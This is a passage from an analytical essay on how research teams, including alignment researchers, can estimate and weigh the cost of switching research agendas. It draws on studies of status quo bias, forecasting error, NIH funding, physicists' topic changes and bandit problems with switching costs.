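Some evidence points the other way. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical choices and found that they picked an option more often when the question described it as the existing arrangement. They saw the same tendency in university staff's real choices of health and retirement plans, and suggested that it might also affect the progress of science. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the hypothetical choices with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments. The bias appeared in three of the four, including a choice between jobs at different colleges.

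In the original scenarios, Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out any cost of switching, so avoiding a real cost can't explain why participants favoured the existing option. A researcher's reluctance is harder to interpret, because changing agendas has real costs and an uncertain result, and Xiao and colleagues describe both as sensible reasons to stay. Status quo bias also differs from a bad forecast, because someone can correctly expect to lose eight months to a move and still turn it down when the gain is worth ten.

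Attachment to sunk costs could have a similar effect. The best hint from science is Baruffaldi and Gaessler's finding that some scientists changed direction after a disaster destroyed their ageing equipment. They may have stayed with their old subject until then because of what they had already invested in it. But continuing to use an old instrument that still works can be a good decision, so the finding doesn't prove that anyone had stayed too long.

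Levitt's experiment provides the strongest evidence of excessive caution because it used random assignment. His website invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin and recorded 22,511 usable tosses. The most common important question, with 2,186 tosses, was whether to quit a job. On important questions, people whose coin came up for change were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people whose coin came up against it. Because the tosses were random, a difference in later happiness between the two groups would be an effect of the changes the coin brought about.

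After two months, Levitt found no significant effect on happiness. After six months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were much happier, by about one standard deviation. If truly undecided people judged their options well, those who changed and those who stayed should be about equally happy on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. Levitt (2021), the published version, adds that people assigned to change by the coin toss were also more satisfied with their decision. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in *Randomised experiment* that people who are truly unsure about quitting a job should probably quit.

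The evidence does not fully support that advice for research agendas. Someone can be happier with a new subject while producing less of value. Six months may also be too early to judge, since ramp-up can last longer. The participants were mostly young, educated men who followed Levitt's popular work and were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. They were also all undecided. People who were sure they wanted to change had no need of a coin, so the experiment included almost nobody who changes too eagerly.

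The economist Kyle Myers has estimated from scientists' own choices that American biomedical scientists require large amounts of extra funding before they will change direction even slightly. Scientists who thought changing direction was easy would accept much less, so his finding counts against the idea that they routinely underestimate the cost. It doesn't show that they overestimate it, since changing direction may really be that hard.

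### How both errors can be common

Researchers can overestimate the cost of a move on average even when most of those who move underestimate it. Suppose 90 researchers are considering a move that would cost each of them 12 months (L + B = 12). If 30 of them guess 6 months, 30 guess 12 and 30 guess 24, the average guess is 14 months, an overestimate.

Suppose the new agenda is worth one and a half times the old one (r = 1.5) and the horizon is 30 months. By the rule, moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10 months. The 30 researchers who guessed 6 months move, expecting to gain the equivalent of 6 months of their old output, but they lose the equivalent of 3. The other 60 correctly stay. A survey of the movers would find that every one of them had underestimated the cost by half.

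With a horizon of 54 months, moving would be worthwhile if it set a researcher back by less than 18 months. Sixty researchers move, and each gains the equivalent of 9 months. The 30 who guessed 24 months are too cautious, so they stay and miss that gain. A study of movers would also leave them out.

The first result doesn't depend on the group being biased. Guesses of 6, 12 and 18 would have been right on average, but with the shorter horizon everyone who moved would still have guessed too low. The same applies to estimates of r, since the people most likely to move are those who most overrate the new agenda. So if a survey found that researchers who changed agenda had underestimated the cost, it would not show that researchers in general do.

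Researchers who switch agendas may also underestimate the benefit. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people often start a project because they don't foresee its difficulties, then overcome them with a creativity they didn't foresee either. He called this the Hiding Hand. If he was right, researchers who switched only because they underestimated the cost may be glad they switched. The outsider benefit is one gain they might have overlooked.

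Scholars disagree about how often projects follow Hirschman's pattern. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, reports that projects in his data cost more and delivered less than planned four times as often as they followed it. Ika, a critic, had found the reverse ratio in 161 projects. Flyvbjerg points out that Ika's figures record how well people thought the projects had performed, whereas his own compare estimated with actual costs and benefits, and that a project's backers have reasons to make it look successful. The same caution applies when researchers judge their own changes of agenda. But neither dataset covers such changes, and a research project that overruns can still produce an idea that nobody planned for.

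Researchers' forecasts of ramp-up time are probably too short, because people make the same error about many similar tasks. Those who move have probably also underestimated the cost more than those who stay. However, the evidence does not show that researchers routinely underestimate the cost and therefore move too often. Levitt's results and the regrets of Redwood's leaders suggest that hesitant researchers may more often err by staying.

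### What a proper test would record

Testing whether researchers underestimate the cost would require forecasts they made before deciding whether to switch agendas, including forecasts from those who stayed. Someone other than the researcher who switched would also have to judge when the ramp-up was complete.

| What to record | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dates for following the papers, reproducing a result, getting a first new result and choosing good problems unaided | Before the decision | Memory adjusts to what happened |
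| The same forecasts from people who considered the move and stayed | Before the decision | Movers are likely to be the optimists |
| The date on which each stage was reached, as judged by a specialist in the new agenda | Every three months | An early success can look like arrival |
| Output of similar researchers who stayed in the old agenda | Throughout | L is a comparison with staying |
| Time given by mentors, and staff who left because of the change | Throughout | Others bear part of the cost |
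| What became of people who gave up or went back | For at least three years | Those who succeed are easier to find |

The table requires a separate forecast for each stage because the error could be limited to one of them. Researchers might predict the date of their first result quite well and still be far too optimistic about when they will be able to choose problems without help.

Such a study could be fairly small. About 25 movers would be enough to estimate the typical ratio of actual to forecast ramp-up time to within a factor of about 1.3, even if a third of them differed from that ratio by a factor of more than 1.8. That would be just enough to distinguish a typical ratio of 1.4, as in Brauer's data, from 1. The study would have to count anyone still ramping up at the end as taking "longer than three years". The Dutch PhD study, by contrast, surveyed only candidates who had finished,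 so its ten-month figure leaves out everyone who dropped out.

Researchers who considered a move and stayed would be harder to find than 25 who moved, because a decision to stay leaves no record. Funders are best placed to find them, since they could ask every applicant which other agendas they had considered and how long each would take to learn, then ask again each year. Funders would have to promise that the answers would not affect funding, because applicants have an incentive to forecast a short ramp-up.

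## How to estimate the cost of a move before making it

Until someone collects such forecasts, a researcher considering a move has to estimate its cost from other evidence. Two studies, one of biomedical scientists and one of physicists, infer the cost from the choices scientists make, but neither gives it in months, as the rule for when a move is worthwhile requires. A team can estimate the cost in months by looking at similar past moves, adding up the time each part of its own move would take, and testing the result in a short trial.

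### The price of a change of direction

The National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of biomedical research, lets most scientists propose their own projects. It also runs targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used scientists' decisions about whether to enter these competitions to estimate how much money it would take to change what they study.

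The method estimates how much extra money would make up for a competition being further from a scientist's earlier work. An algorithm measures closeness by comparing the competition's stated aims with the scientist's publications, and scores them as similar if both often mention topics that are rare elsewhere. Suppose 2% of scientists enter a competition close to their work, and 0.5% enter a more distant one that offers the same money. If 2% would enter the distant one when it offered four times as much, then the extra money makes up for the extra distance. Myers's model also accounts for the number of rivals, because more entrants mean a smaller chance of winning.

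Scientists' closeness to a competition's topic affected whether they entered far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on entry as being at the 80th percentile. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The scientist would want roughly four times the expected funding to choose the average project over the close one.

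Myers estimates that scientists would need to expect about $4 million in grant money to change direction by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. To test whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists did, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both differences faded after four to five years.

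Because Myers looks at decisions to enter, his estimate, unlike the pivot penalty, includes scientists who considered a new direction and turned it down.

### Why $4 million is not lost output

The $4 million is research funding, and a scientist who receives it still has to do the research. It would run a laboratory that spends $500,000 a year for eight years, but the laboratory would almost certainly lose less than eight years of output by changing its direction by 30%.

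The figure also combines several reasons for reluctance. Myers calls it a "behavioral parameter" that depends on equipment (a single instrument often costs over $100,000) as well as on preferences and habits of thought. A scientist who finds a topic dull may demand a great deal of money to work on it and then do the work well. The figure depends too on what scientists believe a move would cost them, so it will be too high if they are too pessimistic.

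The topics may raise the price. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted competitions to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have left those gaps because the topics looked unpromising. Changes of 30% are common in his data, although no ordinary grant pays $4 million for one. Presumably scientists need much less money to make such changes for their own reasons than to pursue someone else's idea.

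A high price for the funder may not be a loss to science either. Myers found signs that targeted competitions attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost. His result is useful to a funder who wants to draw biologists or complexity theorists into alignment, because it shows how quickly the money needed rises with distance. But a researcher who has already decided that a new agenda is interesting can't convert his result into a value for L or B.

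### Learning costs inferred from physicists' moves

Lucas Gautheron's *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* treats changes in a field's attention as a transport problem. It uses the abstracts of 186,162 papers to track how 2,094 high-energy physicists redistributed their effort between 2000 and 2019, then infers the non-monetary costs that would explain those changes.

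Suppose areas A and B must each lose 100 physicists, and areas X and Y must each gain 100. Sending 50 from each old area to each new one would meet these totals. But suppose 80 of those leaving A went to X and 20 to Y, while 80 of those leaving B went to Y and 20 to X. If people mostly avoid unnecessary learning, then the moves from A to X and from B to Y must together take less learning than the moves from A to Y and from B to X.

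The example also shows why the method cannot estimate a move's cost in months. If every move cost twice as much, the arrangement with the lowest total cost would stay the same. It would also stay the same if leaving A cost everyone an extra five months, because 100 people have to leave A under any arrangement. Physicists' moves show which routes cost less than others, but not how long any of them took.

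Gautheron found a correlation of 0.76 between the inferred costs and a measure of the "knowledge gap" between areas, meaning what someone from one area would still have to learn to work in the other. Differences in the knowledge gap therefore account for a little over half of the variation in inferred costs (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Both quantities come from the same physicists' publications, so the correlation may be higher than it would be with an outside measure of learning. Still, it supports the assumption that physicists mostly moved to areas where they could use what they already knew.

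Copying the method for alignment would be difficult, because seventy agendas have 4,830 possible moves between them, counting each direction separately, and few of these can have been made often enough to estimate their cost. For a cruder version, a team can list what a competent researcher in the new agenda knows, mark what its own members lack, and rank possible moves by the number of marked items. The ranking shows which moves are harder, but the team needs other methods to estimate how much harder.

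### Starting from what happened to others

Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy, also proposed a remedy now called reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg later applied to large construction projects. The forecaster finds a set of similar past cases (the reference class), looks at how long they took, and adjusts that figure for whatever is special about the new case. People usually start from their own plan instead and add a little for delays.

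The size of the adjustment should depend on how well people can predict such things:

forecast = class average + p × (own estimate − class average)

Here p is the correlation between people's own estimates and the actual results in similar cases. If the estimates don't predict the results at all, p is 0 and the forecast is the average for those cases. Suppose people who made a similar move took 12 months on average to reach the established rate, and a researcher expects to take 6. If p is 0.4, the forecast is 12 − 0.4 × (12 − 6), or 9.6 months. With the correlation of 0.77 that Buehler and colleagues found for students finishing a thesis, the forecast would be about 7.4 months, but a thesis near completion is much easier to predict than a move into an unfamiliar subject.

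The figures from ARENA and MATS cover only the early stages, so an alignment team will have to collect its own reference class. It could ask people in the new agenda when they started and when they first chose a worthwhile project without help. Asking for dates is better than asking how long it took to settle in, because people can check dates against old messages and code. The team should also ask who started at the same time and gave up, because those people will be missing from the group it asks.

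Even a few earlier cases help. If nothing distinguishes the new move from n earlier ones, the chance that it will take longer than all of them is 1 / (n + 1). A team that treats the slowest of five colleagues' moves as the worst case will therefore be too optimistic about one time in six.

A narrow reference class, such as people who went from interpretability to debate experiments, may contain only two cases. A broad one, such as everyone who changed agenda within experimental alignment, has more cases, but many will be less relevant. There is no rule for choosing between them. If the estimate is 5 months from the narrow class and 11 from the broad one, the gap gives some idea of how uncertain the forecast is. Picking the convenient figure brings back the original bias.

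### Adding up the parts

Another approach is to list everything that will take time and give each item a low, a middle and a high value. Project planners often estimate the average of each item as (low + 4 × middle + high) / 6. The invented figures below are for an interpretability researcher who is considering debate experiments. They are in months of lost output rather than calendar months.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Estimated average |
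|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to follow the papers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Reproducing results | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Slower work on the first new projects | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Rebuilding tools | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.3 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

The middle values add up to 4.6 months, but the averages add up to 5.9 because tasks can overrun by more than they can finish early. Rebuilding tools might take half a month less than expected, but it could easily take three months more. Adding up the most likely value of every item therefore underestimates the total, even if each value is right.

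The four items often share a cause, so they are more likely to reach their high values together than if they were independent. A badly documented subfield, for example, makes papers harder to follow, results harder to reproduce and tools harder to rebuild. Planners estimate the spread of an item as (high − low) / 6. The spread of the total is about 1.1 months if the four items vary independently and about 2.1 months if they rise and fall together.

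High values are safer to take from the slowest cases in the reference class than from intuition. Even the worst-case forecasts of the thesis students Buehler studied were usually too optimistic, so an intuitive "high" value may be closer to a middle one. The total should also be compared with the reference class. If the list comes to 5 months of lost output and similar movers lost 9, the list has probably left something out, such as the time to develop judgement.

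### One move, worked through

Now suppose, again with invented inputs, that the researcher spends one month rebuilding tools and produces nothing in that time (B = 1). They then start work on the new agenda at 20% of the established rate, and their output rises evenly to 100% over 9 months.

Average output over those 9 months is halfway between 20% and 100%, or 60%. The researcher loses 40% of 9 months, so L is 3.6 months and L + B is 4.6 months, the same as the middle values in the table. Over 24 months they produce as much as an established researcher would in 24 − 4.6 = 19.4 months. To match 24 months in the old agenda, each month in the new one has to be worth 24 / 19.4 = 1.24 times as much. Over 12 months the ratio is 12 / 7.4 = 1.62.

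Over 6 months this shortcut fails, because it counts the whole loss from learning although part of it falls after the horizon. The output has to be added up directly. After the month of rebuilding, 5 months remain, and the researcher's output t months into them is 0.2 + 0.8 × t / 9 of the established rate. Adding this up over 5 months gives

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 5² / (2 × 9) = 1.00 + 1.11 = 2.11 months of established output.

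The new agenda then has to be 6 / 2.11, or 2.84 times as valuable. The shortcut would have given 4.29.

If learning takes 18 months instead of 9, L is 7.2. Over 24 months, the ratio is 24 / 15.8, or 1.52. Over 12 months, there is time for only 11 months of learning, which produce 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 11² / (2 × 18) = 4.89 months of output, so the ratio is 2.45. Over 6 months, the output is 1.56 months and the ratio is 3.86.

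| Planning horizon | Value needed with 9 months of learning | Value needed with 18 months of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| 12 months | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| 6 months | 2.84 | 3.86 |

The required value rises more if the horizon shrinks from 24 months to 12 than if the learning time doubles. A researcher on a one-year grant and one with a permanent post could therefore agree on every estimate and still reach opposite decisions.

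These figures assume that the researcher eventually does as well as a typical specialist. If some of the judgement they left behind is never replaced, their output in the new agenda might stay 10% lower throughout. The 19.4 months of output would then shrink to 17.5, and the value needed over 24 months would rise from 1.24 to 1.37 (24 / 17.5). Replacing the middle values in the table with the averages raises it less, to 1.33. A lasting outsider benefit would lower the value needed in the same way.

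The relative value of the new agenda is usually the most important estimate. Suppose the researcher thinks it is worth 1.5 times the old one and expects learning to take 9 months. Over 24 months, the move gains 1.5 × 19.4 − 24 = 5.1 months of old output. If learning takes 18 months instead, the move loses 0.3 months. If learning takes 9 months but the new agenda is worth only as much as the old one, the move loses 4.6 months, and if it is worth twice as much, the move gains 14.8. A week spent finding out how good the new agenda is will therefore probably be more useful than a week spent refining the ramp-up estimate.

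### A trial with an end date

A researcher can try the new agenda before committing to it. Suppose they believe it is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 2 times the old one. Staying for 24 months yields 24 units, and moving for good yields an average of 1.4 × 19.4, or 27.2. Now suppose the researcher spends three months in the new agenda, learns which value is right, and goes back if it is 0.8. If they go back, they produce about 0.5 units in the trial and 21 afterwards, or 21.5 in total. If they carry on, they produce 38.8. The average is 30.1, almost three months of output more than moving for good.

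The trial takes no extra time if it succeeds, because its three months are also the first three months of learning. But this calculation holds only if the trial always gives the right answer. If the trial is right only 80% of the time, the average falls to 27.9, barely better than moving without one, so a trial is worth running mainly if its test is accurate.

The researcher should write down the test before starting, because afterwards almost any result can look encouraging. The test cannot be how much they produce. By the end of the third month, even someone exactly on schedule is working at only 38% of the established rate. Two better questions are whether the learning is going to plan and whether the agenda is as valuable as it seemed. For the move to debate experiments, the researcher might require three things:

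- By the sixth week, their own code reproduces a particular published result on how often judges are right.
- By the tenth week, a specialist outside the project reads a proposal for their next experiment and would be willing to spend their own time on it.
- By the end, they have tested the assumption that matters most for the agenda's value, such as whether debate still helps when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

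A specialist is a better judge of the result than the researcher, whose confidence is likely to be highest soon after the first successes. Three months is a guess at the right length for the trial, since a longer one gives a more reliable answer but wastes more time if the answer is no. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives exploratory work two weeks, but its researchers already have their tools, while a researcher changing agendas would still be rebuilding theirs.

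A trial also reveals little about the slowest part of the move, learning to choose problems well. Nobody can demonstrate that skill in three months, so the reference class remains the best source for estimating how long it takes to develop. A trial limits losses only if the researcher can return to their old work. If their team gives away their old post or lets their old code break, the estimate for a permanent move applies from the first day.

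### Keeping a log

A researcher can use small tasks during a trial, such as reproducing a result or cleaning a dataset, to measure how far off their forecasts tend to be. They can write down how long they expect each task to take, then divide the actual time by the forecast.

Suppose five tasks take 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.0 times as long as forecast. The researcher should multiply their remaining forecasts by the median, about 1.4. An expected loss of 3.6 months from learning then becomes about 5, and the value needed over 24 months rises from 1.24 to 1.34. The mean, 1.74, is the better multiplier for adding up many tasks, because one large overrun can outweigh several small ones. With only five tasks, though, the mean depends heavily on the 3.0.

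Multiplying a forecast to correct it is more reliable than trying harder to be realistic, since practice did little to improve the forecasts in Brauer's study. Anyone who starts correcting their forecasts should also log the uncorrected figures. Otherwise they may come to expect the correction and lower their first guess, which would cancel it out.

A team can keep one shared log, which fills up sooner than individual logs and also provides a reference class. The log should include low and high estimates for each task. If the actual time exceeds the high estimate in four tasks out of ten, the team's ranges are too narrow, and its ranges for a change of agenda probably are too.

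### How much better the new agenda has to be

A new agenda can be better than the old one and still not be worth moving to, as the worked example shows. Economists and mathematicians study this kind of choice as a "bandit problem", after the nickname for slot machines. A gambler must choose each turn between several machines whose payouts are partly unknown. In 1974 Gittins and Jones proved that the gambler does best by giving each machine a score based on that machine alone and always playing the one with the highest score. This score, now called the Gittins index, is roughly the smallest fixed payment the gambler would accept to give up the machine for good.

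This works if changing machines is free. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, asked what happens if it is not. Their simplest case has two options with known, steady payoffs. The current one pays a₁ each month, the other pays a₂, and moving to it costs c once. Each month counts for a fraction ρ of the month before, so an endless stream of payments is worth 1 / (1 − ρ) times a single one. Staying is worth a₁ / (1 − ρ) and moving is worth a₂ / (1 − ρ) − c, so moving is better only if

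a₂ − a₁ > c × (1 − ρ)

The right-hand side is the cost of switching, spread over the months in which the benefit arrives. The new option has to beat the old one by this margin. If ρ is 23/24, the whole future counts as 24 months. In the worked example, the old agenda yields 1 unit a month, and the 4.6 lost months are worth 1.24 units each, or 5.7 in total. Spread over 24 months, that gives a margin of 0.24, the same answer as before. The answers match because this calculation counts the whole loss on the day of the move, although a researcher actually incurs it over the first ten months.

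The margin applies in both directions. If moving back costs as much as moving out, a researcher in the new agenda should return only if the old one becomes worth 1.24 times the new. While the new agenda is worth between 0.81 and 1.24 times the old, researchers should stay where they are. Two researchers who agree on what each agenda is worth can therefore both be right to work on different ones. Someone who moves whenever the latest results favour the other agenda will repeatedly bear the cost of moving for small gains.

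Uncertainty complicates the rule. Banks and Sundaram's main result is that, once switching has a cost, no way of scoring each option separately always leads to the best choice. The value of the present agenda depends on the alternative, because the cost of coming back matters only if the researcher might come back. That cost is irrelevant to someone leaving for an agenda of known value, who will never return, but a high cost is a reason to hesitate before leaving for an agenda of uncertain value, since the researcher may need to return.

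They prove this with an example that is useful for research. Each of two options is either a lasting success, which pays 1 every period, or a failure, which pays nothing, and one period of work shows which. The current option has an 18% chance of success and the other has a 54% chance. Switching costs 0.5, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Staying for one more period and switching only if the current option fails is worth 0.592, while switching at once is worth 0.580, even though the other option is more likely to succeed. Staying is better because the current option can be tested now without a switching cost, while going back to test it later would cost more than it is worth.

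The difference is small, and halving the value of each successive period makes the gambler very impatient. The answer can change with less discounting or a smaller chance of success. But the example fits a common situation. An interpretability researcher who is about to leave, and could find out with one quick experiment whether their old idea works, may do best to run it first, because they are unlikely to rebuild the set-up later.

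Banks and Sundaram also mention a related problem, which Weitzman solved in 1979, where one pays for an option only on first using it and can return to it for free. In that problem, scoring each option separately does lead to the best choice. Changing research agendas falls between the two problems. Much of the learning is a one-off cost, but skills fade and code stops working, so returning is never quite free.

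Mathematicians have not found a simple general solution to this problem, which Glazebrook and Minty (2009) call "famously intractable" in *A Generalized Gittins Index*. In 1996, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed giving each project two scores, one for continuing it and one for switching to it. These scores identify the best choice in only some cases. Niño-Mora's *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties* shows how to compute such scores when switching causes delays as well as costs, which is closer to a ramp-up period. Researchers don't need to compute the scores, since the inputs are guesses. But the idea is still useful, because it means holding an agenda to a higher standard when deciding whether to move to it than when deciding whether to stay with it.

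### Ways to lower the cost

In the worked example, avoiding the month of rebuilding altogether would lower the value needed over 24 months from 1.24 to 1.18, while halving the learning time would lower it to 1.13. Speeding up learning could therefore help more, though the evidence for most ways of doing so is indirect and comes from outside alignment.

A partial move reduces the losses from switching by less than one might expect. Suppose the new agenda is worth 1.5 times the old one, and the researcher gives it half their time until they have finished learning. At that pace, rebuilding takes 2 months and learning takes 18. Over 24 months they produce 10 units in the old agenda, 8.1 in the new one while learning, and 6 in the last four months, for a total of 24.1. Moving full-time would yield 29.1 and staying would yield 24. The half-time move postpones nearly all the benefit and requires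 as much learning as a full-time move, or more if the frontier is moving.

With a half-time move, the old code keeps running and the researcher can return at any time. This suits someone who doubts that the new agenda is better, while a quick move suits someone confident that it is. The calculation assumes that an hour of learning is worth the same at any pace, which nobody has tested for research agendas.

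Another kind of partial move is to a closer topic. This has better evidence behind it, from the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured and from Yang's "conservative adventurers". An interpretability researcher who wants to work on debate could begin by using probes to detect when a debater shows internal signs of doubting its own argument. They would keep their tools while learning the problem, and would produce something that debate researchers lack. But these studies compare people who chose different paths, so they don't show that planning a long move in short steps works better than making it all at once. Each step also requires new learning, and an intermediate topic is worth the detour only if its results are useful.

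Collaborators seem to matter most for moves between distant areas. Gautheron found that physicists' connections to other researchers played a larger part in these moves than in moves between close areas. Physicists with more varied collaborators also changed their interests more, though curiosity may explain both. The pivot penalty remains even with a collaborator, but a researcher who starts working with one before leaving the old agenda can do the early learning while still productive.

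A team can also hire a specialist, though teaching colleagues may take as much time as it saves. Suppose a specialist shortens the learning time of three colleagues from 9 months to 6, so that each loses 2.4 months of output instead of 3.6. That saves the team 3.6 months in total. If the specialist spends a day a week with each of them for those six months, the teaching also takes 3.6 months. Any net gain then has to come from the specialist's other two days a week and, probably more important, from the team working on better problems from the start.

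The laser builders Collins studied needed contact with people who had a working laser, so a team moving to debate should look for someone who has run debates with human judges, even if a theorist has written more about them. If finding this specialist delays the move by three months, the team may lose more time than it saves by learning faster. If the specialist comes from another alignment team, the field also loses the work they would have done there.

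Funders could pay researchers to learn a new agenda. Myers knows of no grant meant only to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory, since funders nearly always expect research in return. In the worked example, such a grant would have to cover 4.6 months of work, far less than the $4 million that biomedical scientists seemed to want. It would not reduce the lost output, but the funder would bear the loss instead of the researcher. That could persuade people to make moves that help the field but hurt their own record. Myers found that winners drifted back after four to five years, so a funder who wants a lasting change may have to keep paying for work in the new agenda.

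Finally, a researcher can make it easier to return to the old agenda. Banks and Sundaram's reasoning implies that the easier it is to come back from an uncertain option, the less promising it has to be to be worth trying. Spending a week documenting the old code, or agreeing with the old team on a date by which the researcher may reclaim their post, therefore makes a move less risky even if the researcher never goes back. These measures are harder for a team, because somebody has to stay behind and keep the old work going.
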